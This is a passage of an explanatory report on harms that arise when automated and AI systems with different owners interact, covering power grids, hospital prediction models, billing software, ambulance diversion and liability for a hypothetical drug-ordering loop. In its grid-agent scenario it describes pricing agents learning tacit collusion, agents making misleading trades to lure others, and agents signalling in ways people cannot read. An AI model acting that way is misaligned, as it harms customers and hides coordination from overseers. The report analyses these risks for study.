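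FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) summarised an earlier industry study, which had put the number of systems at about 315,000 and the cost of changing them at €65–175 million. Technicians had to visit most sites. The last deadline was the end of 2014, but pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work ran late, partly because it involved so many network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. ENTSO-E calculated that even after the German programme and a similar one in Italy, about 8,200 MW of small generators across continental Europe would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz, above the safe limit of around 6,000 MW.

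The remedy resembles varying the settings of the risk rules in Kohli's simulated market. It is more likely to work on a grid, because an inverter can't predict when others will disconnect and do so before them. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual reduction has been compulsory for new inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to steady the frequency. Neither the problem nor the solution involved AI, since the inverters followed a fixed threshold and then a simple curve.

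### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as the first European blackout driven by excessive voltage. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. When high voltage made a generator disconnect, any reactive power it had been absorbing stayed on the grid, so the voltage rose further and the next generator disconnected.

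| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
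| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Many renewable plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as Spanish rules allowed. A plant that produced 100 MW and absorbed 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 after halving its output, regardless of the voltage. Operators also had *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, but had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when power swings were making the voltage too low.

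Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on lines where most of Europe stops at 420 kV, and some generators were required to stay connected only up to that same 435 kV. That left no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect en masse. The automatic emergency plans worked as designed, but they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

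Some plants were individually at fault because they disconnected below the required voltage or without the required delay. Others made the problem worse while following the rules. ENTSO-E found no single root cause, and Power Magazine reports that none of the factors would have brought down the system alone. The blackout is therefore closer to a collective harm than the 2003 blackout was. AI does not appear among the causes, but the case suggests one way AI agents might contribute to such a failure. Changes in plants' trading schedules can change their output quickly, so software that made many plants respond to the same price within seconds could also move the voltage.

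### Data centres that leave together

Customers can destabilise a grid by disconnecting, just as generators can. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times in case the short circuit had cleared, but each reconnection caused another. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* records six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each reduced the local voltage to 25–40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

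Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. Many were set to count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, to stay on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counting rule. Each makes sense alone. The line reconnects because many faults on overhead lines clear quickly, and the data centres count dips to protect their computers from unstable power. Judging by NERC's timings, delaying the second and later rounds of reconnection by about 45 seconds would have prevented three dips from falling within one minute. But neither the line's owner nor a data centre could have found the conflict by testing its own equipment.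 The harm was collective but small, with frequency rising from 60 Hz, the North American standard, to 60.047 Hz and returning to normal in about four minutes.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 am. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid. The high voltage then caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, although the two figures add up to 4,069 MW. The second wave was 37% as large as the first and there was no third, much as rounds of selling die out when the loop gain is below 1. PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, with no serious effect on reliability.

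At most, AI contributed to these events by using electricity. The data centres' protective equipment disconnected them, and neither NERC nor PJM says how much of their computing was for AI. AI matters because it is increasing the number and size of data centres. In an April version of an alert, NERC (2026) warned that demand from computing could grow exponentially within four years, and that planning studies had not predicted the sudden losses.

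NERC issued the alert on 4 May 2026, requiring grid companies to take seven actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large drops and swings in demand occur within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses". The actions include testing data centres when they are first connected and studying how their protective settings respond to faults, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of December. PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through brief disturbances until 2027.

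NERC has also warned of a "high impact" risk from the power swings that training AI models can cause, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait at the same time to exchange results. Suppose 100,000 chips each alternate between 0.5 and 1 kilowatt. If they switch in step, the site's demand swings by 50 MW, whereas if each chip switches independently, most of the changes cancel and total demand typically stays within about 0.1 MW of its average. A single owner can cause these swings with one training run, without any interaction between different owners' systems.

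### A grid run by AI agents

Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which AI agents control much of a grid. An agent in each home manages heating, appliances, solar panels and a battery. Other agents combine many homes into a *virtual power plant*, which sells their spare power and flexibility as if they were one power station. Further agents trade power across borders and help national operators forecast demand and prevent overloads. Four kinds of problem arise in this scenario.

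The first is herding. A favourable forecast for renewable energy leads several trading agents to buy electricity, and the price rises slightly. Agents that follow trends buy too, the trade press reports the increase, and agents that read the news buy more. Eventually a power station fails or some traders sell to take their profits, and the price crashes. This feedback loop is plausible, but the trigger is odd, since a forecast of more wind or sun would normally make electricity cheaper.

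In the second, competing sellers learn to match one another's price increases, a form of tacit collusion already familiar from pricing agents. Darius and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a simulation by Paudel and Das, in which learning agents set prices for competing car-charging companies. The agents scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, which Darius and colleagues interpret as moderate collusion.

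The third adds agents with different strategies. Some follow trends, some buy when prices look too low and sell when they look too high, and some make small misleading purchases to lure the trend-followers. Darius and colleagues expect bubbles to form and burst unpredictably. But they also say that the agents betting against trends steady the market, so the outcome must depend on the mix. They don't calculate how many of those agents it would take to steady it.

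The fourth is unplanned signalling. Agents that learn to control a grid together may start sharing information through signals that people can't read. These signals work in the conditions where the agents learned them but may fail in an unfamiliar emergency. An attacker who worked them out could also send false ones. In the scenario, coordination then breaks down, protective measures fail and a blackout spreads. Agents have developed such signals in research, but the later steps are conjecture.

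The step from a chaotic market to a blackout is the least developed. High prices harm customers without overloading a line, and operators can overrule the market to keep the grid stable. A less speculative danger is that agents will shift physical demand to the same hours. Suppose 1,000 cars each need three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If the charging is spread evenly over a nine-hour night, the cars draw 2.3 MW. If each car's agent picks the three cheapest hours, they draw 7 MW together and may overload the local network, even though every owner saves money. If the price in those hours then rises, agents that learn from last night's prices may all move to the same new hours. Staggered start times would help, as staggered frequencies did for inverters, but some owners would have to pay more.

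Darius and colleagues cite two simulations of learning agents for the grid, and neither tests this kind of bunching. In the second, Zhang and colleagues built agents that control voltage and decide when a message to another agent is worth sending. The agents sent up to 30–40% fewer messages while keeping the voltage at least as stable as before. Such agents learn to work towards a shared goal, which the charging agents of 1,000 separate car owners would not have unless someone gave them one.

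## How hospital and insurer systems distort one another's data and decisions

Power stations and data centres can disturb one another within seconds, but AI systems in healthcare may take months because they are often linked through a patient's record or a bill. A model that predicts kidney injury changes how doctors treat patients, the treatment changes what goes into the records, and other models later learn from those records. Hospitals' billing software and insurers' claims software also respond to each other's output. Modern AI is already used in both cases, but most of the evidence that medical models spoil one another's data comes from simulations.

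### When a saved patient looks like a false alarm

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 200 of them show a worrying pattern of blood pressure and breathing. If nobody acts, half of those 200 will deteriorate, compared with 5% of the other 800. The hospital installs a model that flags the 200. Staff treat them early and prevent 80 of the 100 expected cases.

| | Nobody acts on the alarms | Staff act on the alarms |
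|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Alarms that look correct | 50% | 10% |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged | 71% | 33% |

The model is as good as before, and 80 people are better off, but the records now show no harm for those 80 high-risk patients. A second model trained on those records learns to associate the pattern with a 10% risk. If staff treat only patients with a predicted risk of at least 20%, replacing the first model with the second leaves all 200 untreated, and the 80 cases that treatment had prevented occur again.

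Keeping the older records helps for a while. If the hospital trains on one year without a model and k years with one, the risk that the records show for the pattern is

(100 + 20k) / (200 + 200k).

This is 30% after one year, 20% after three and 18% after four, when the new model stops flagging the pattern. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on real intensive care records with similar results. Retraining on the full history worked better than updating with recent data alone, and repeated updates could increase false alarms even when a standard measure of accuracy looked stable.

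Neither model in the example malfunctions, and the second would have learned the correct risk if the first had not been in use. The harm therefore comes from using them together, although a hospital that owns both models is better placed to discover such a harm than the two Amazon booksellers were.

Doctors can have the same effect on the records without any model, by treating a danger they recognise. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to test how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of serious bleeding, did no better than chance. Age, which doctors can't treat, did far better. The researchers attribute the difference to successful treatment, but the comparison can't rule out other reasons why haemoglobin might be a weak predictor.

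### Vaid's simulations

Researchers had warned by 2019 that medical models could lose accuracy because of their own success. Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York then used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to estimate how much accuracy hospitals' models might lose (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023). They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who had the bad outcome. Most of the losses were in *specificity*, the share of patients without that outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

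| What the simulated hospital did | Measure | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained a model that predicts death, after using it | Specificity | 9–39% |
| Built a model that predicts death, after using one that predicts kidney injury | Specificity | 8–15% |
| Used both models at once | Share of predictions both correct and still valid | 1–28% |

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on the retraining runs. The researchers split the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next by changing some recorded deaths to survivals, and retrained it on the altered records. In the Boston data, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, which means the model would have raised false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors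 instead of 56. This happened even though doctors in the simulation saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted.

That loss is surprisingly large for so few changed records, and saving ten times as many patients added much less to it. Average specificity over all the retrainings was 0.60 when the model was not used, 0.48 when doctors saved 5% and 0.41 when they saved 50%. One reason may be that the main simulations also included neglect. To represent doctors relaxing too much, the researchers changed 1% of the patients whom the model had rightly judged safe into deaths. A model that must catch 90% of deaths, including some in patients who look healthy, has to raise many more alarms. But Vaid and colleagues write that retraining also did damage with little or no neglect, so neglect is unlikely to explain all of the loss.

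The kidney model affected the death model because some deaths follow kidney injury. The training records contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 were linked to a kidney injury in the previous 72 hours. When use of the kidney model prevented 185 of them, the specificity of the later death model dropped from 0.63 to 0.54.

The result for simultaneous use depends more on an assumption that whenever doctors acted on one model's prediction, the other model's prediction for that patient became invalid because the patient's condition had changed. At the highest rate of use, this assumption invalidated 12,803 predictions across the two models. In reality, some treatments for a failing kidney would leave a forecast of death roughly right. The suggested remedy, issuing new predictions after every change in care, is sensible in any case.

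### What happened in real hospitals

Records become misleading in this way only if acting on a prediction prevents harm, and often it may not. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for kidney injury. The alerts changed what doctors did, but neither trial found that patients did better. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. Alerts like these would leave few rescued patients in the records to distort a later model.

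Retraining can also work well. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) replayed six years of emergency visits, and retraining every six months raised the accuracy of admission forecasts from 83.0% to 85.9%. But a replay of past visits cannot include doctors' reactions to the forecasts. The result shows that retraining helps when conditions change for reasons other than those reactions, which is compatible with Vaid's findings.

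*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. All four drifted from their performance in testing, and their stated probabilities usually became unreliable before their ranking of patients did. The drift was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. The study excluded retrained systems, so it does not test the loop that Vaid simulated, but it suggests that hospitals also have more ordinary problems to fix, such as missing and late data.

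The closest thing to a real case comes from Scotland, where the health service has used the third version of a risk score called SPARRA since 2012–13 to estimate almost everyone's chance of an emergency admission. Family doctors can see the scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version, trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when the third was already influencing care. If doctors had given extra help to people with high scores, the new version would underestimate those people's risk. The researchers did not measure whether this had happened. They proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would be slightly less accurate. In the example of the 200 patients, this would keep the estimate at 50%, so treatment would continue. But doctors would also keep seeing an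 old, high estimate after a new drug had made the condition harmless.

### When accuracy rises because patients die

The opposite loop is more dangerous because it makes a model look better. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers a scarce heart-and-lung support machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for one group of transplant patients. They don't get the machine and they die, so the next version of the model predicts 0%. An improved machine might now save some patients in this group, but the hospital would have no record of this because it doesn't offer them the machine.

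van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients improves. In one of their examples, a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because they live longer, although fast-growing tumours respond better to it. Say that with radiotherapy 70% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months, and that without it only 20% of the fast group do. Under the new policy the gap between the groups widens from 30 points to 50. The model separates them better than before, and in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die.

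A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore scrap the model that saved 80 patients and keep the one that cost 20 their lives.

### Recording what staff did

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* sets out a recommendation from Vaid's team that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction has influenced. *Exchange of Quantitative Computed Tomography Assessed Body Composition Data* describes part of what this would require, an existing tag in a widely used health data standard that marks information as coming from an AI model. Hospitals would still have to record whether anyone acted on that information.

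Such a log does not repair the data by itself. If staff treated all 200 flagged patients, the log contains no untreated flagged patients to learn from. In Vaid's simulations, neither removing the affected patients nor telling the model about earlier interventions fully restored performance. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that telling the model about interventions can backfire, because doctors treat the sickest patients and a model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports more positive results from giving a model its past predictions as an input. This greatly improved accuracy in some tests, though the results depended heavily on the rule for turning predictions into decisions.

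Ansari and colleagues instead correct the score that the model receives. In simplified form,

true share of correct alarms = observed share + (cases prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the example, this gives 0.10 + 0.08/0.20 = 0.50, which is correct. The method also worked in their simulations, where the uncorrected figure was off by about 65% once the model had raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. The 0.08 is difficult to obtain because no hospital observes the cases it prevented. It has to estimate them by comparing treated and untreated patients, and it can't be sure that the two groups were otherwise alike.

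A randomised trial avoids that problem, but some patients have to go without the alarm. If the hospital withheld it for 20 of the 200 patients, about ten of them would deteriorate, including eight whom the alarm could have helped, and the risk estimate would still be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes how to reweight the treated patients in such a trial so that they also count towards the estimate. This led to better choices between models than using the untreated group alone. Once a model is part of normal care, however, many doctors would consider it wrong to withhold its alarms.

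### Hospitals code more, insurers pay less

Billing couples the systems of hospitals and insurers, which have opposing financial interests. For many American hospital stays, the insurer pays according to a severity tier. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that secondary diagnoses can move a stay into a higher tier. *Coding intensity* is the level of severity and complexity reported in a hospital's bills. AI scribes draft notes from the audio of consultations, and other software suggests billing codes. A more detailed note can raise the bill for the same care, even if the note is accurate.

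Advisory Board (2026) lists three responses open to insurers, which are to pay more, move expensive visits to a cheaper tier (*downcoding*) or cut their rates. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), insurers often downcode using automated rules, without reading the medical record. Hospitals then appeal, and insurers often reverse their decisions. The scribes are modern AI, but some of the insurers' tools may be much simpler.

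A hypothetical example shows why neither side stops using its tool. A coding tool costs a hospital $0.5 million a year and raises its payments from an insurer by $2 million. A review tool costs the insurer $0.5 million a year and cuts those payments by $2 million. With both tools running, payments return to their original level and each side is $0.5 million poorer. But if either side gave up its tool alone, it would save $0.5 million and lose $2 million in payments, so both keep going, like the farms that share a reservoir. A small hospital that never bought a tool would also lose $2 million if the insurer's rules cut its ordinary bills. HIT Consultant reports the same concern about small and rural providers.

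The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, brought hospitals, insurers and developers together in January 2026 and published its *Administrative AI* (2026) in April. *Administrative AI* by Manatt Health, a firm that supported the meetings, reports an early observation that AI can reduce one organisation's burden while increasing the number of transactions between organisations. Much of this concerns *prior authorisation*, in which a doctor needs the insurer's approval before treating a patient. Shryock (2026), in *Why AI may be making your administrative burden worse*, reports that when both sides automate it, they can exchange more messages, denials and appeals without settling the medical question, and each cycle costs both of them more. The head of one insurer told Becker's, in *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*,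 that the two sides' automated systems really are working against each other.

Both sides still expect AI to save them money. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, citing Reuters, reports projected 2026 savings of nearly $1 billion for the insurer UnitedHealth and about $400 million for the hospital company HCA. Each figure covers only one company's budget, so their sum would not show whether the health system as a whole saves money.

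### Are patients sicker, or just better documented?

Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, said that investors, insurers and providers all admitted in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity", according to Advisory Board. Reported revenue gains vary a lot. Doctors with a scribe brought in about $3,000 a year more in a study at the University of California, San Francisco, while HIT Consultant describes a health system that gained over $1,000 per provider per month.

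The insurers' main evidence is the study by Wennberg and colleagues, which analysts at Blue Health Intelligence prepared for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. Inpatient costs for the insurers' members rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and BenefitsPRO (2026) reports that the analysts attributed a fifth of the rise to AI-powered coding. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that $663 million of inpatient and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationally "may be tied" to such coding. Most of the increase came from a tenth of the hospitals. Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) reports that the share of eligible admissions coded as complex at those hospitals rose from about 47% to almost 60%.

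Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports that diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss after childbirth rose from 3% to 15% between 2022 and early 2025 at hospitals with fast growth in coding, and from 5% to 7% elsewhere. Transfusions at the fast-growth hospitals rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, quotes the reply that doctors treat many such cases with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion does not make the diagnosis false. That is fair, but it doesn't explain the fivefold rise. Hospitals may have started to record mild cases that they used to ignore, in which case the new bills would be accurate and more complete than the old ones.

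The AHA calls the insurers' accusations "unsubstantiated" and says patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved out of hospital. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. But hospitals calculate the index from the codes on their bills, so fuller coding also raises it, which weakens this evidence. The AHA has better grounds for accusing insurers of hypocrisy. Private insurers in Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, receive more money for sicker members, and a federal advisory commission reported in 2025 that these insurers' own upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments.

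Neither side's figures isolate the effect of AI. Coding guidelines changed over the same years, and hospitals that buy AI tools may also be the ones that try hardest to raise revenue. Much of the extra spending is a transfer to hospitals from insurers, and eventually from the people who pay premiums, rather than waste. The cost of the contest itself is a clearer loss, but there are few good figures for it. AI scribes also have benefits unrelated to billing. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites a study of 263 providers in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using a scribe.

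The contest can also distort medical models. A model trained on billing codes from the fast-growth hospitals could treat anaemia after childbirth as five times as common as before and much less serious. *Clinical Model Autophagy* (2026) describes a related danger, in which AI-written notes are used to train later models and rare features of disease gradually disappear from the record. The paper is theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured either effect in a working hospital.

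### Ambulances that nobody has room for

Hospitals also pass patients to one another through *ambulance diversion*, in which a crowded emergency department asks crews to take new patients elsewhere. Suppose five hospitals can each handle ten ambulances an hour and each receives nine. If one diverts, the other four receive 11.25 each and have reason to divert as well. The arithmetic is the same as for five power lines, except that an overloaded line has to disconnect, whereas the first hospital could still have handled its nine ambulances. When all five divert, the ambulances still have to go somewhere, so patients travel further and no hospital gets relief.

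Ambulance diversion predates modern AI and needs no software beyond a status board. Sarang Deo and Itai Gurvich modelled it in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion* (2011) and found that when hospitals decide separately, each may divert ambulances to avoid its neighbour's overflow, and they can then lose the benefit of sharing their capacity. In the same year, Yu-Chu Shen and Renee Hsia reported on heart attack patients in four Californian counties. Of those whose nearest emergency department was on diversion for at least 12 hours that day, 19% died within 30 days, compared with 15% when it was not diverting. Days with long diversions are also busy days, which may account for part of the gap.

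Massachusetts banned nearly all ambulance diversion in 2009. Laura Burke and colleagues studied emergency departments in the Boston area and found that patients did not stay longer after the ban, even though more of them came. A hospital that stopped diverting on its own might have been overwhelmed, but the ban applied to every hospital at once. Software that forecasts crowding could bring the problem back if each hospital used it to turn ambulances away earlier than its neighbours. A regional dispatcher with the same forecasts could instead send each ambulance to a department with room.

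Hospitals that share reserves of beds or ventilators can similarly keep fewer of them. Suppose ten hospitals each keep six spare intensive care beds, twice the standard deviation of each hospital's daily demand, for a total of 60. If demand at each hospital varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is 3 × √10, or about 9.5, so twice that, or 19 shared beds, would give the region the same protection. But each hospital has to trust the others to release a bed when it needs one. In a flu epidemic, they also all need beds on the same days, so the region would need all 60.

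## Who sees the whole system and who answers for it

A regional ambulance dispatcher can see every emergency department and tell crews where to go. Most coupled systems have nobody in that position. When the parts of such a system cause harm together, it is hard to say who could have prevented it, and there may be nobody who has to compensate the victims. There appears to be no court case in which AI agents with different owners caused harm even though each worked as intended, so this section uses a hypothetical one.

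### A queue for medicine

A hospital group uses 100 packs of a heart drug a day and buys them from a wholesaler that can ship about 100 a day. A small clinic buys a few packs a month from the same wholesaler, which fills orders as they arrive. The hospital group buys through an AI agent, and the wholesaler sells through another. A software vendor built both agents on a language model from a separate developer.

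The selling agent calculates the delivery time in days by dividing the number of packs on order by 100. The buying agent keeps enough packs, on the shelf or on order, to last 25% longer than that. Delivery normally takes four days, so the buying agent aims for 500 packs.

One day a lorry breaks down, 100 packs go out late, and the delivery time rises to five days. The buying agent's target rises to 625 packs, so it orders 125 extra. Those join the queue and add 1.25 days to the delivery time, so the buying agent orders another 156. Each extra order is 1.25 times the last. After five rounds the hospital group has ordered 1,026 packs that it doesn't need yet, and the delivery time is just over 15 days. The clinic's next order goes to the back of the queue. One of its patients runs out of the drug and suffers permanent heart damage.

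Each agent would pass a test on its own. If the delivery time rises to five days and stays there, the buying agent places a single extra order of 125 packs. If customers keep ordering 100 packs a day, the late lorry adds only one day to the delivery time. Even testing the agents together could miss the problem. The multiplier is 1.25 times the hospital group's daily use, divided by the number of packs the wholesaler can ship in a day. If a vendor ran the joint test using a wholesaler that could ship 150 packs a day, the multiplier would be 0.83 and the queue would settle.

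| Owner | What it could see | What it could foresee | What it could change | What a victim could allege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text that passes through its model | That agents will deal with one another, but not by which rules | The model, for every customer at once | The model was defective |
| Software vendor | The rules of both agents, though not both customers' data | That its buying agent would meet its selling agent | Both rules, with an update | The agents were unsafe together |
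| Hospital group | Longer delivery times | That big orders lengthen a queue | Its safety margin | It ordered carelessly |
| Wholesaler | Bigger orders | That customers react to delivery times | How it shares out stock | It rationed carelessly |

### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with it, and blaming the whole group, which ignores the difference between people who did a lot and people who did almost nothing. He asked instead what each person contributed and whether that person had a good excuse. Not knowing is a poor excuse for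 someone who should have known. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, which companies assemble from parts that many people wrote.

AI agents add a difficulty because nobody at the hospital group decided to order 1,026 extra packs, whereas Thompson's officials did make decisions. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that agents can produce unlawful outcomes by interacting, sometimes without any human directing them. He distinguishes between deviant behaviour (which departs from what people expect of a system), unlawful behaviour (which breaks a rule or a contract) and criminal behaviour. The queue for medicine is deviant at most, because neither agent broke a rule.

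Thompson's test is still useful here because the four owners' excuses are not equally good. The vendor wrote both rules and sold them to companies that trade with each other, so it has the weakest claim that it could not have known. Classifying the harm as "diffusion of responsibility", Critch and Russell's category for harms with no primarily accountable group, would hide that difference.

### No owner holds all the records

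The hospital group's records show a supplier taking longer and longer to deliver, which looks like a shortage. The wholesaler's records show a customer that keeps ordering more, which looks like a wave of illness. Both sets of records are accurate, but both explanations are wrong. Someone who merged the records by time would see that each rise in orders came after an increase in delivery time and before another.

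The vendor might be able to merge its customers' records, but customers often insist, with good reason, that a supplier keep their data separate. If the vendor also served rival wholesalers, the merged records would give it much of the information it needed to keep all their prices high.

Financial firms face more scrutiny than most, yet they report knowing little about AI systems they did not build. The evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the October survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which only 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, only 24% of firms said they knew their outside suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*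 (2026) adds that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously. Firms presumably know even less about the agents on the other side of a deal than about the systems they pay for.

Missing records are the easiest of these problems to solve where an authority can demand the records. Researchers could trace every E-mini trade in the flash crash to an account because all the trades took place on one exchange. Hospitals and wholesalers have no equivalent central source of records.

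### Nobody gains enough from the repair

Suppose that loops like this one do $200,000 of harm in an average year, and that finding and preventing them would cost $70,000, so the repair is clearly worth making. But $150,000 of the harm falls on patients of the clinic. The hospital group loses $25,000 on stock it doesn't need, the wholesaler loses $20,000, the vendor loses $5,000 in customers who leave, and the developer loses nothing. No owner would spend $70,000 to save at most $25,000. Even if all four split the bill, they would pay $70,000 to save $50,000.

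This differs from the ten farms with one reservoir, where the owners suffered all the damage and an agreement would have made each of them better off. Here the people who would gain most from an agreement don't own any of the systems and may not know the systems exist. The usual remedy is to let victims sue, so that whoever caused the harm has to pay for it.

### What a victim has to prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) will replace the EU's main law on defective products, which dates from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 law.

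The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, add that companies that provide AI systems should count as manufacturers. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

The best argument for the clinic's patient relies on the directive's definition of a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court must consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it. This clause comes closer than any other in the directive to recognising collective harm. The patient could argue that the vendor sold a buying agent knowing that it would deal with selling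 agents, including the vendor's own. The vendor would answer that both agents did what the vendor had promised. The patient's argument is probably stronger, but it would be much weaker if the wholesaler had bought its agent from another company, because the vendor could not have known that agent's rule.

Suing the other three owners would be harder. The model is a component of the agents, so its developer is liable only if the model itself was defective and made the agents defective. The developer is also not liable if the vendor's design of the agents caused the defect. The hospital group and the wholesaler are not manufacturers unless they built an agent for their own use or substantially changed one. Otherwise, the patient would have to sue them under national law, usually for carelessness, and each could reply that it had bought a reputable product, tested it and used the normal settings.

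Two agents from different vendors that meet on an open market would normally count as separate products under the directive. A lawyer might argue that one is a component of the other, since the directive's definition includes items that are "inter-connected with" a product. But a manufacturer is liable for such a component only if it made, authorised or consented to the connection, and according to the recitals, making a connection technically possible is not consent.

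Several of the directive's other rules would help the patient once a court had found a defect:

- If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek a share from the others.
- The vendor's bill does not shrink because somebody else's act also contributed, so it could not reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the hospital group's orders.
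- A court must presume a defect or a causal link if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can still rebut the presumption.
- The vendor can escape by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That its own tests found nothing would not be enough, and supply-chain researchers have known for decades that ordering rules can feed on themselves.

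If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, they can also ask the court to make a defendant hand over evidence. But the rule applies only to defendants, so if the patient sues the vendor alone, the directive gives no access to the hospital group's and the wholesaler's records, which together would show the loop. National rules may help if the patient knows what to ask for.

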